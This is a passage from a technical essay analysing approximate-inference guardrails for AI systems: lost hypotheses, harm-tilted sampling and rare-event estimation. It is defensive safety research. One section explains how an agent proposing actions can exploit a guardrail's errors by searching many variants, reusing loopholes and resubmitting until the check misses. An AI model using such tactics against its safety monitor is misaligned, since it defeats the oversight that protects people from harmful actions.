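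An operator can also use the learned number Z to check for lost hypotheses. If a GFlowNet is exact, Z is the total reward of all hypotheses, so no list of distinct hypotheses can have a larger total. The operator can add up the rewards of all the distinct hypotheses that any search has found. If the sum exceeds Z, the GFlowNet is wrong on this query, though the operator may not be able to tell which hypothesis caused the error. In the five-row example, a GFlowNet that has lost E has a Z of 0.99 times the true total, so the rewards of all five hypotheses add up to about 1% more than Z.

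Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. Ten copies of a network with the same starting model and objective are not independent, so they may all miss the same hypothesis. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing it, all ten would miss it only about once in a thousand times. In Blessing and colleagues' 50-dimensional tests, samplers with quite different designs all lost modes, and an operator comparing only those samplers might have wrongly concluded from their agreement that they had found every mode.

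## How each kind of error affects the bound

In his 2024 essay, Bengio divides a trained sampler's errors into three kinds. The sampler can have *missing modes*, which are plausible hypotheses that it almost never produces, or *spurious modes*, which are incorrect hypotheses that it treats as plausible. It can also have the right hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities.

He calls missing modes the "really serious danger" because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm, though this happens less often than it would if the system kept only one hypothesis. Spurious modes worry him much less. If an implausible hypothesis wrongly predicts a catastrophe, the guardrail rejects a harmless action, but it still considers the correct hypothesis. For inaccurate probabilities, he suggests more training and using confidence intervals to cover the remaining error.

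We can test this ranking on the five-row example. Suppose D is the true hypothesis, so the action's real risk is 30%, and let δ·P(τ*) be 0.04 and the plausibility cut α be 0.03. With the exact posterior, all three rules from the 2024 paper then give 0.30. The table shows the values they give if a guardrail uses the sampler's probabilities, q, instead of the posterior. F is a spurious hypothesis that takes half of the total probability, which halves the weights of the other five.

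| Error in q | Harm predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product | Largest harm in the plausible set | Largest product, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D is missing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| F is present and predicts 4% harm | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| F is present and predicts 0.1% harm | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| D has a weight of 0.028, and A gets the rest | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

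All three kinds of error can make a bound unsound. The plausible set gives the same bound in each of the last four rows because each error removes D from the set and leaves C as the most alarming member. The two values of 0.90 are sound only by luck, because once D is gone or weakened, the largest product belongs to E, which is even more alarming than D.

### False hypotheses can hide true warnings

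Bengio's argument about spurious modes is correct if a false hypothesis is added without changing the other hypotheses' weights. The cautious bound is a maximum, and adding a candidate can't lower a maximum. But a sampler's probabilities add up to one, so F's share has to come from other hypotheses. D's weight falls from 0.04 to 0.02, which is below the cutoff, so the reported bound falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

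The rule that uses the largest product fails for a different reason. If F predicts 4% harm, its product is 0.02 and D's is only 0.006, so the rule returns F's prediction of 0.04. It would do the same even if all of F's weight came from A and D kept its weight of 0.04, because D's product would then be 0.012, still less than F's. The plausible set would still report 0.30 in that case. A spurious hypothesis is therefore harmless to the plausible set only if the true hypotheses stay above the cut, and harmless to the largest-product rule only if no milder hypothesis has a larger product than theirs.

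The essay's rule, a threshold on the product, can also fail. With a threshold of 0.01 and the exact posterior, the guardrail rejects the action because of D. If F predicts a 4% chance of harm, the guardrail still rejects the action, though for the wrong reason. If F predicts 0.1%, no product exceeds 0.006, and the guardrail approves an action with a 30% risk of harm. Spurious hypotheses that predict almost no harm can therefore make the guardrail less cautious, even though, as Bengio says, those that predict catastrophe make it more cautious.

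Training objectives that protect against missing modes also tend to produce spurious modes. In Minka's example with two linked variables, the approximation gave so much probability to impossible combinations that the probability of the rarer of the two real cases fell from 1/4 to 1/16. A guardrail with a plausibility cutoff of 0.1 would have excluded that case, even though the sampler still produced it.

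As Bengio also points out, spurious modes are easier to catch than missing ones because they appear in the sampler's output. About half of all draws would be F, and checking them against the data would show that F fits badly. The program then has to discard F and rescale the other weights before it applies the cut, which brings D back to 0.04, because applying the cut first would remove D. The check also works if the false half is spread over a million hypotheses, since about half of the draws will still fit the data badly. Bengio gives two reasons to worry less about spurious modes, and the fact that a program can detect them is a stronger reason than the claim that they only add caution.

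### Small errors in the probabilities

A small error can change the bound a lot when a hypothesis's weight is near the cut. With α at 0.01, E's exact posterior weight is barely high enough to keep it in the plausible set, and the bound is 0.90. If the sampler gives E a weight of 0.0099, E drops out and the bound falls to 0.30. A guardrail could use confidence intervals, as Bengio suggests, and keep every hypothesis whose interval reaches the cut. An interval of 0.007 to 0.012 would keep E. But Bengio proposes to estimate the inaccuracies from training errors, which mostly reflect the hypotheses that training visits often, and E is not one of them.

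Calling a probability "slightly wrong" can also be misleading when a sampler builds hypotheses piece by piece. The probability of a finished hypothesis is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so their errors multiply. If a hypothesis takes 100 steps and each step's probability is 2% too low, the total is 0.98^100, or about 13%, of what it should be. After 1,000 steps, it is too low by a factor of several hundred million. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a network that assigns slightly too little probability to an unusual kind of explanation may do so at every step. For long hypotheses, an inaccurate probability and a missing mode therefore differ only in degree.

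The predicted harm, h(τ,x), can also be wrong, even if the posterior is exact. If a hypothesis is a computer program that doesn't output a probability of harm, the guardrail has to estimate one by simulating the action many times or using a neural network. Random simulation errors usually make the cautious bound too high, because the bound is the maximum of many noisy estimates. Suppose 100 plausible hypotheses all give a true harm probability of 1%, and the guardrail runs 100 simulations of each. There is an 84% chance that at least one hypothesis produces harm in four or more of its runs, which would make the reported bound at least 4%.

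Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a network estimates E's prediction at 3% instead of 90%, finding E doesn't help. If the operator knows that no estimate of h is off by more than e, the guardrail can add e to the bound. With a limit C of 5% and an e of 2%, it would block any action whose estimate exceeds 3%. If e is 5% or more, it blocks practically everything.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a less drastic response for a predictor that gives a range instead of a single number. The guardrail checks the upper end of the range and can deploy the answer, abstain or defer. With a 5% limit, for example, it might release an answer with a harm estimate of 1% to 3%, withhold one with 8% to 20%, and ask a person to review one with 3% to 8%.

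How a guardrail measures error also matters. Bengio and colleagues assume in their 2026 safety case that the predictor's probabilities get close to the posterior's in absolute terms, but their guardrail acts on changes in log-odds. Suppose releasing an answer raises the posterior probability of harm from 0.01% to 1%. A predictor that gives 0.01% whether or not the answer is released is off by less than one percentage point, yet it misses a hundredfold increase. The absolute error must therefore be very small to guarantee anything about a rare catastrophe.

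### Lowering the cut to allow for errors

If an operator knew how badly q can underweight a hypothesis, the guardrail could compensate exactly. Suppose that for some number c,

P(τ|D) ≤ c · q(τ) for every hypothesis τ

The smallest such c is the largest ratio of posterior to sampler probability, M, from the comparison of training objectives. Any hypothesis that belongs in the plausible set has P(τ|D) ≥ α, and therefore

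q(τ) ≥ P(τ|D) ÷ c ≥ α ÷ c

So the set {τ : q(τ) ≥ α/c} contains every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α. The largest predicted harm in this set is at least as high as the cautious bound, so the guarantee still holds. When F takes half of the probability, c is 2. The threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.015, D qualifies because its weight is 0.02, and the reported bound returns to 0.30. For the scaled product, multiplying the bound by c corrects the error.

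The rule that uses the largest product has no such correction when data is limited. With enough i.i.d. data, it works without one for any c below 2, because the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 and q eventually gives that hypothesis more than half of the probability. Any hypothesis with a larger product than the true one must then predict more harm, as in the original proof.

A large c makes the guardrail slower and more cautious. With α at 0.01 and c at 100, the cutoff falls to 0.0001. Up to 10,000 hypotheses can then qualify instead of 100, and finding all of them with 99% probability takes about 138,000 draws from q instead of 921. Any one of them can block an action, even if its true posterior is far below α, because the inequality doesn't limit how much q can overweight a hypothesis. In the exploding-bandit experiment, guardrails with a very low α rejected almost every action.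 If q gives a plausible hypothesis zero probability, no finite c satisfies the inequality.

Older sampling methods depend on this constant. In *rejection sampling*, which John von Neumann introduced in 1951, a program draws candidates from an easy proposal distribution and keeps each one with a probability that depends on the ratio of target to proposal. *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) explains that the method requires a known upper limit on this ratio and that the program rejects most candidates if the limit is loose. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the limit is often too loose to be practical or doesn't exist, especially in high dimensions.

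The ratio matters even for methods that don't require its value. *Independence Metropolis–Hastings* is a form of MCMC that draws each new candidate from a fixed sampler, whatever the current state. *Error bounds for simultaneous Wasserstein contractive adaptive increasingly rare MCMC* (2026) gives a bound on its error that is multiplied by 1 − 1/c at each step. When c is 100, the bound takes 69 steps to halve. *A New Perspective on Reverse Diffusion for Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) does not assume that the ratio is bounded, so it lacks this kind of guarantee. It argues instead that its proposals place the chain in a high-probability region of the target. That is reasonable for estimating averages, but the hypothesis a guardrail needs may lie outside such a region.

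Estimating c as the largest ratio seen so far in the samples has the same weakness for a guardrail as the Pareto test of a sampler's weights. Unless the sampler draws E, that ratio is about 1, and the operator has no reason to lower the cut. *An Easy Rejection Sampling Baseline via Gradient Refined Proposals* (2023) uses this estimate for rejection sampling, with at least 500 samples per round.

An engineer can make c finite by mixing the prior into the sampler. A program that draws from the prior 10% of the time and from q otherwise will produce every hypothesis with at least a tenth of its prior probability. The sum in Bayes' rule is at least the contribution of the hypothesis that fits the data best, so c is at most 10 divided by that hypothesis's prior. In the valve example, the best-fitting hypothesis has a prior of 0.8, so c is at most 12.5. If the best-fitting hypothesis is a 100-bit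 program, the limit is about 10^31. This bound is valid, but a guardrail that used it would again have to search impossibly many hypotheses.

### When an agent chooses the action

So far, the action has been fixed, but in practice an agent chooses which action to propose and may consider many alternatives. Suppose a guardrail passes each harmful action with probability 1%, independently of the others. If an agent proposes 100 different harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 proposals, it is over 99%.

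Real errors are not independent. A hundred variants of the same action may all depend on the same hypothesis, in which case the agent doesn't get a hundred separate chances to pass the guardrail. But an agent that learns from past decisions can do much better than random guessing, since it can make small changes to whatever came closest to passing and reuse any loophole it finds. In the bandit experiment, the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous, so an agent seeking profit would tend to end up with actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, even if it didn't intend harm.

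Even an estimator with no overall bias underestimates the risk of the actions an agent selects. Take 100 actions that each have a 10% risk, and suppose the guardrail's errors in log-odds follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.9%. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail should reject all the actions, but it will typically accept the one with the lowest estimate.

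Economists call this the *winner's curse*. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how optimizing against even a highly accurate model can exploit its errors, making the chosen policy look substantially better than it is. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines why researchers trust such results: the model is accurate, stable or calibrated, or they evaluated the policy with a separate model trained on held-out data. None of these reasons rules out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomized trial. The 2025 paper avoids the curse during evaluation by using real outcomes that the optimizer never saw. A guardrail can't rely on this for catastrophic actions, because it would have to let some of them happen to observe their outcomes.

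The closest experiments concern *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a learned reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If the reward model's score is an estimate of safety, the setup resembles an agent that considers N actions and proposes the one that looks safest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on typical answers but inaccurate on typical *selected* answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that selection moves into the extremes quickly, with about half of the selected answers coming from the top 1% of scores when N is 64.

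Whether a larger N helps or hurts depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to true quality, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, so selection keeps improving the result. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score is eventually almost no evidence of quality, and selection becomes no better than random choice. Gui and colleagues also prove that selection can end up worse than random, even with bell-curve errors, if the errors are largest for the worst answers. This case is a concern for guardrails, because dangerous actions are often unusual, and a learned estimator tends to be least accurate where it has seen little data. In one simulation that failed this way, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

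Failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. In the worst of these, choosing the highest-scoring answer instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. These tests probably understate the danger from an agent, because the model that wrote the answers had not been trained to exploit the reward models.

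Testing with a small N is also weak evidence of how a guardrail performs with a larger one. Suppose the estimator is wrong only about the 0.1% of actions that it rates safest. Picking the action it rates safest will select one of these about 1% of the time when there are 10 candidates, and about 63% of the time when there are 1,000. Developers would therefore need to test a guardrail against at least as much search as the agent can do.

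A common defense is to combine several estimators and trust the most pessimistic one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work finding that such ensembles reduce reward model exploitation but don't eliminate it. If all the estimators have lost the same hypothesis, they would share the same loophole.

The theorem for the plausible set covers all actions at once, so with an exact posterior and a complete search, an agent can't make the cautious bound less reliable by trying more actions. This remains true after the correction with c, because c compares the weights of hypotheses and doesn't depend on the action. An average accuracy over typical queries doesn't give this protection, because the agent decides which queries the guardrail receives.

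An incomplete search loses the immunity because an agent can resubmit a harmful action until the search misses the alarming hypothesis. If the guardrail draws new hypotheses for each query and misses the alarming one 1% of the time, an agent that submits the same action 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one approval. The guardrail can prevent this by keeping every hypothesis it has found and checking new proposals against the whole list. But if it has never found the alarming hypothesis, the agent can still get approval for any action that only that hypothesis would flag.

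In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They ask how to correct conservatively for a predictor's dangerous mistakes, and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". They also note that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for inputs that cause errors.

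### Whether training itself favors optimism

Training optimizes, just as an agent does. In the abstract of the talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars), Bengio asks whether training could "create loopholes with an optimistic bias regarding harm". Such a bias would be worse than random error because the mistakes would all favour approval, even before an agent searched for them.

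The 2026 safety case gives a partial answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a limit that the designers set. They group all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad · R_shell

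R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The argument depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because the training objective rewards only agreement with the posterior, not what happens after a predictor answers. Training could still favor dangerous predictors, but only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something the optimizer responds to.

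Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

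Missing modes are a good reason not to assume that a predictor's errors are independent. A predictor that has lost the hypothesis that a certain style of conversation is harmful can misjudge all 10,000 messages as a result. If 1% of predictors have lost the hypothesis, the share that makes all the mistakes is about 1%. The omission may barely affect the training loss, just as the reverse KL divergence barely changes when a sampler drops E. The safety case warns more generally that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. It adds that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't confirm it.

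The theorem therefore gives some reason to doubt that training selects for optimistic errors, but much less reason to think that errors will be unrelated to one another. An agent can also exploit unrelated errors. If the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful messages, with no connection between its mistakes, a chatbot that has learned which ones pass can send only those. The safety case leaves adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

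## Harm-tilted sampling

A sampler that follows the posterior produces hypotheses in proportion to their plausibility, regardless of how much harm they predict. In the five-row example, hypothesis E gives harm a probability of 90% but appears in only 1% of draws. Bengio's 2024 essay describes how people hesitate before a risky decision when they think of a disastrous scenario that fits everything they know. For a more effective search that imitates this, Bengio proposes sampling hypotheses from P(H | harm, a, c, D), where H is a hypothesis, a is the action and c is its context.

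In the notation used so far, his target is

π(τ) = P(τ|D) · h(τ,x) ÷ h̄(x)

where h̄(x) is the posterior average harm. *Harm-tilted* is just a descriptive name, since the essay doesn't give the method one. Statisticians speak of tilting a distribution when they multiply it by a factor that favors some outcomes.

The two expressions agree because Bayes' rule can treat harm as one more observation:

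P(τ | harm, x, D) = P(harm | τ, x, D) · P(τ | x, D) ÷ P(harm | x, D)

The first factor is h(τ,x). The second is P(τ|D), provided that the choice of action is not evidence about which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues also make this assumption in the 2024 paper. The denominator is h̄(x). Drawing from π in effect means supposing that the action has already caused harm and sampling hypotheses that could explain it.

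| Hypothesis | Predicted harm | Share of posterior draws | Share of harm-tilted draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 60% | 16% |
| B | 0.02 | 25% | 14% |
| C | 0.05 | 10% | 14% |
| D | 0.30 | 4% | 32% |
| E | 0.90 | 1% | 24% |

Ten draws from the posterior miss E 90% of the time, while ten harm-tilted draws miss it 6% of the time. Finding E with 99% probability takes 459 draws from the posterior or 17 harm-tilted draws.

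Hypothesis D has the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, so it is the most probable hypothesis under π and the one that Proposition 3.3 selects. The normalizer, h̄(x), is the average harm, 0.037. To get the cautious bound, a guardrail would treat the draws as candidates, discard any with a posterior below the plausibility cut α, and report the highest predicted harm among the rest.

### How much the tilt helps

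Tilting multiplies a hypothesis's share of the draws by h(τ,x) ÷ h̄(x), which is about 24 for E. If the average harm is above a guardrail's limit C, the guardrail can block the action without searching further. Otherwise, any hypothesis that predicts harm above C also predicts more than the average, so tilting increases its share.

Harm-tilted sampling can take far fewer draws when an action looks safe on average. Suppose the average harm is 0.01%, C is 5% and α is one in a million. Finding a hypothesis with weight α that predicts harm above C then takes about 4.6 million posterior draws for 99% confidence, but at most about 9,200 harm-tilted draws.

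But the multiplier can never exceed 1 ÷ h̄(x), which is 10,000 in this case. That is far too small to satisfy the theorems if the true hypothesis is a 100-bit program, because tilting would reduce the number of draws needed from about 10^32 to 10^28 at best.

### Sharper tilts

An exponent, β, can make the tilt stronger. (This β is not the penalty weight from reinforcement learning.) It matters a great deal whether the exponent applies to the predicted harm alone or to the whole product.

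| Target, up to a constant | A, B and C together | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(τ\|D) · h(τ,x) | 43% | 32% | 24% |
| P(τ\|D) · h(τ,x)^5 | Less than 0.01% | 2% | 98% |
| [P(τ\|D) · h(τ,x)]^10 | 0.1% | 95% | 5% |

When only the predicted harm is raised to the power β, plausibility counts for less as β grows. β = 5 seems ideal for the cautious bound, because nearly every draw is E. If we add a far-fetched hypothesis, G, with a posterior of one in a million and a predicted harm of 100%, it makes up about 0.02% of the draws at β = 5 but 79% at β = 100. A guardrail with α = 0.01 would have to discard every draw of G.

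Raising the whole product to a power concentrates the draws on the hypothesis with the largest product. This suits Proposition 3.3, and Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar, sampling theories at a low temperature, which means a high β. But the method is unsuitable for the plausible set because at β = 20, E's share of the draws is about 0.3%, lower than it would be when sampling without regard to harm.

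Engineers could also sharpen the target by accident when training the sampler by reinforcement learning, with the posterior as the reference model and the logarithm of predicted harm as the reward. A KL penalty weight of 1 gives the harm-tilted distribution, but a weight of 0.01 raises predicted harm to the hundredth power, and the sampler then mostly produces G.

### Older forms of the same idea

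The formula is much older than its use in AI safety. *Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution by drawing from another, called the proposal, and correcting each draw with a weight. If the quantity being averaged is never negative, the best proposal is proportional to the original distribution times that quantity, which for average harm is π.

Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020) point out in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference* that a single draw from this proposal gives the exact average. Suppose the draw is D. Its weight is its posterior divided by its tilted probability, 0.04 ÷ 0.324. Multiplying that weight by D's predicted harm of 0.30 gives 0.037, and any other hypothesis would give the same answer. But calculating the tilted probability requires already knowing the average.

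The usual way to handle an unknown constant is to divide the weights by their sum. Rainforth and colleagues show that this limits accuracy, because it uses the same draws to estimate two sums, one that includes harm and one that doesn't. In the five-row example with 100 draws, even the best proposal for this method has a typical error of about 11% of the average, compared with about 28% for sampling from the posterior.

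They avoid the limit by estimating the sums separately, each with its own proposal. This generally takes three proposals, but two are enough for a quantity that is never negative, such as a probability of harm. Goliński, Wood and Rainforth had introduced a version with trained networks in 2019, and in tests its errors were sometimes below the usual method's theoretical minimum. In another test, the squared error shrank roughly as log(N)/N² with N draws, instead of the usual 1/N. But the proposals in that test could match their targets exactly, which an engineer can't expect with hypotheses about the world.

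Researchers have also fitted the approximate posterior to the decision it will be used for. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) describes a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. Most of the posterior lies in a safe range, but a small second mode lies near the temperature at which the plant would melt down. The operator approximates the posterior with a single bell curve. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence puts the curve on the large mode and ignores the small one. Minimizing the forward KL divergence gives a wider curve, but it still understates the chance of a meltdown and leads to the wrong decision. A curve chosen for the quality of the decision leads to the right decision, even though it describes the posterior less faithfully.

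Their practical algorithm alternates between choosing an action and fitting the approximation to the product of the posterior and that action's *utility* (a constant minus the loss). In small classification experiments, it outperformed ordinary approximate inference, especially when some mistakes led to much larger losses than others. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) later applied the idea to another approximation method.

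A guardrail shouldn't use this algorithm unchanged, because multiplying by utility tilts the distribution towards hypotheses under which the action turns out well. If the loss is the probability of harm and the constant is 1, E's share falls from 1% to 0.1%. That tilt is valid for finding the action with the highest expected utility, but finding an alarming hypothesis requires the opposite tilt.

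### Drawing from the tilted distribution

The simplest method is to draw hypotheses from a posterior sampler and resample them in proportion to their predicted harm. This works for any action without new training, but it doesn't help the search, because resampling can't raise the largest predicted harm among the draws. If the draws don't include E, resampling can't add it.

An engineer can instead train a sampler on the product P(τ) · P(D|τ) · h(τ,x), with the action x as an input to the network. A GFlowNet, for example, can be trained on this product because it accepts any nonnegative reward. Including h makes the training objective sensitive to harm. Dropping E from an otherwise perfect posterior sampler raises the reverse KL divergence by 0.010 nats, while dropping it from a harm-tilted sampler raises it by 0.28. If the engineer also trains an ordinary posterior sampler, they can estimate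 the average harm by dividing the harm-tilted sampler's learned total by the posterior sampler's.

The third option is *sequential Monte Carlo*, which builds many hypotheses in parallel, one piece at a time. After each step, the program copies the most promising partial hypotheses and discards others. It chooses which to copy using a *twist function*, which estimates how well each partial hypothesis will score once complete. With a good twist function, the program would copy a partial explanation containing a jammed gauge long before the explanation was detailed enough to predict what happens when the valve opens.

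The ideal twist function is as hard to compute as the answer itself. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which deals with language models and events that are properties of the finished text. The ideal score for a partial text is the probability that the event will eventually occur, so the score for an empty text is the probability that the program is trying to estimate. Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to approximate twist functions. But if the event is binary, their training needs examples in which it happened, and getting those can require searching for a rare event.

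### Results on rare events

Neither Bengio's essay nor the 2024 paper tests harm-tilted sampling on a harm bound. The closest experiments use similar tilts to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Most of these experiments search over a language model's inputs or outputs, whose probabilities before tilting are much easier to calculate than those of hypotheses about the world.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimation methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The methods estimate how often a particular token, or word fragment, will be a model's top prediction when the model is given random text. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true frequencies with 2^32 (about four billion) random inputs. Each method could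 use only 2^16 (about 65,000) runs of the model.

Their two importance sampling methods favored inputs that raised the model's score for the target token. This score rises gradually as an input gets closer to producing the token, so it helps guide the search before any input succeeds. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or its scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare event, without searching for inputs that caused it. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain random sampling.

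This ranking depended on a correction that a guardrail operator couldn't make. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, where the scoring formula has no finite value, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark with a formula that can handle zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no successful input and so estimated a probability of zero. A guardrail that made this mistake would assign zero risk to a dangerous action.

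Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that moves through the model's internal states and raises the required score in stages. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did better because it tended to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates much more heavily seems more appropriate for a guardrail, until false alarms make the system useless.

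In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

The ideal proposal for measuring these rates is the model's own distribution multiplied by 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others. Angell and colleagues approximated it with altered versions of each model that gave harmful answers more often. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their proposals could also mix in the original model's probabilities, so that every answer the original could give remained possible.

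Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, using more than 300 whose probabilities they could check independently. They trained a copy of the language model to make each event more likely while penalizing it for straying too far from the original. On the most easily verified events, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such an event were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. A rival method, which used MCMC to change one text a little at a time, got no hits on events rarer than about one in 100,000.

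Yang and colleagues also separate the event from the signal that guides the search. If the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the search can favor any text containing a delete command. Many of those texts will be false positives. These only waste samples, but a signal that is low for some real cases can make the search miss those cases. A guardrail could similarly tilt towards every hypothesis in which the pressure is high, then check each one using its predicted harm.

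### An estimate that looks precise and is wrong

These gains depend on the proposal covering every important way for the event to happen. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* how badly a proposal can fail without visible signs. In one case their theorem covers, a quantity follows a standard bell curve, and an accident happens if it is above 4 or below −3. A search finds only the upper region, so the engineers draw samples from a bell curve centered on 4 and weight them to correct for the change.

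About 98% of the real accident probability is in the lower region, but this proposal reaches it only about once in 800 billion draws. The estimate settles near 0.00003, but the true probability is 0.0014. The draws agree closely with one another, so the estimated error is small.

Arief and colleagues observed the same failure in a simulation with two dangerous regions whose total probability was as low as 10^−24. One standard method, which repeatedly moves a single bell curve towards the event, found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its apparent error was mostly under 5%. Another method, which approaches the event through a series of easier thresholds, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. An average that is 50% too low might be tolerable, but the cautious bound could be wrong by far more, because the missed region may contain the most alarming hypothesis.

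To fix this, they train a classifier that deliberately draws the dangerous region too large, then estimate the probability of the enlarged region, which is an upper bound on the probability of the true one. In a simulation of a self-driving car following a human driver, about 1,000 runs gave a precise estimate of this bound in under seven minutes, while plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months. The guarantee assumes that if a situation is dangerous, any situation more extreme in every respect is dangerous too. That is reasonable for hard braking, but computer programs have no comparable ordering from mild to extreme.

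### What tilting leaves unsolved

A harm-tilted sampler can lose modes like any other sampler. If it collapses onto E, the guardrail still blocks the action, because one plausible hypothesis above the limit is enough. Collapse onto the mild hypotheses, A, B and C, is dangerous. Together they still have 43% of the tilted distribution, and a network that trains on its own samples might settle on them and never produce D or E.

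As with a posterior sampler, this could not be detected from the samples alone. Yang and colleagues therefore penalize the proposal's concentration on the texts it produces, which is easier to measure. They warn that the observed weights can't certify coverage of texts the proposal doesn't produce.

Tilting also makes the search depend on the estimate of predicted harm. Suppose a network estimates E's predicted harm at 3% instead of 90%. E's share of the tilted draws then falls from 24% to about 1%, roughly the same as under posterior sampling. If the estimate is zero, a harm-tilted sampler never produces E. A posterior sampler would still produce it 1% of the time, and a slower, more careful calculation might then correct the estimate.

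An error in the other direction can also hide E. If the network gives A a predicted harm of 50% instead of 1%, A takes 91% of the draws and E's share drops to under 3%. This error is easier to notice, since A is drawn constantly and a careful check would show that its predicted harm is wrong.

If half the draws come from the posterior and half from the tilted distribution, each hypothesis is drawn with at least half its posterior probability, however wrong the network's harm estimates are. With a perfect posterior sampler, finding E would then take at most 919 draws, and only about 35 if the harm estimates are right.

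Finally, each action has its own tilted distribution, whereas one list compiled from posterior draws serves every action. With a cut of 0.01, compiling the list takes about 921 draws. Tilted sampling takes 17 draws per action, so it uses more draws in total once there are more than 54 actions. However, with the list, the guardrail must compute up to 100 predictions for each action. Tilting is most useful when the cut is so low that no program could compile the list.

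A network that takes the action as an input doesn't need retraining for each action, but an agent that learns which actions pass may start choosing actions unlike those the network was trained on.

### When the proposer and the guardrail share a network

Bengio gives a reason to worry less about hypotheses that even a tilted search would miss. In his design, the same neural network proposes actions, by sampling from P(action | outcome, context, D), and checks them, by sampling hypotheses from the tilted distribution. If the network's approximate posterior lacks a hypothesis, neither task can use it. This should make it harder for the system to base a plan on a danger that its guardrail misses.

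Sharing a network with the guardrail doesn't prevent accidents. If the network has lost the hypothesis that the gauge is jammed, it may propose opening the valve simply to increase production, and the guardrail will approve. The plant can then explode even though nothing in the system represented the danger. Sharing a network arguably makes this kind of accident more likely, because a separately trained guardrail might have kept the hypothesis.

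Bengio's answer is to train the network on every theory that humans have written down, so that it misses only theories that humans also miss. His preference for short descriptions favors these theories, because a new theory has to be spelled out in full while a published one needs only a reference. Picking one document out of a billion takes about 30 bits. A network trained this way should include the theory that gauges can jam. But no published document says that this particular gauge has jammed, so the sampler still has to combine the general theory with the month's readings to produce that hypothesis.

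The argument also assumes that a hypothesis is either present in the network or absent from it. But the network answers the two questions from different inputs, and training only approximates each answer. The network could use the jammed-gauge hypothesis well when planning how to raise the pressure, yet give it almost no probability when explaining how opening the valve caused harm. Underestimating the predicted harm would have this effect even if the approximate posterior were perfect.

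The reassurance doesn't apply when the guardrail checks a separate AI system, a use listed in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. The other system may have learned hypotheses that the guardrail lacks, or it may have found a loophole by trial and error.

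## Exploration, annealing and checking proposed hypotheses

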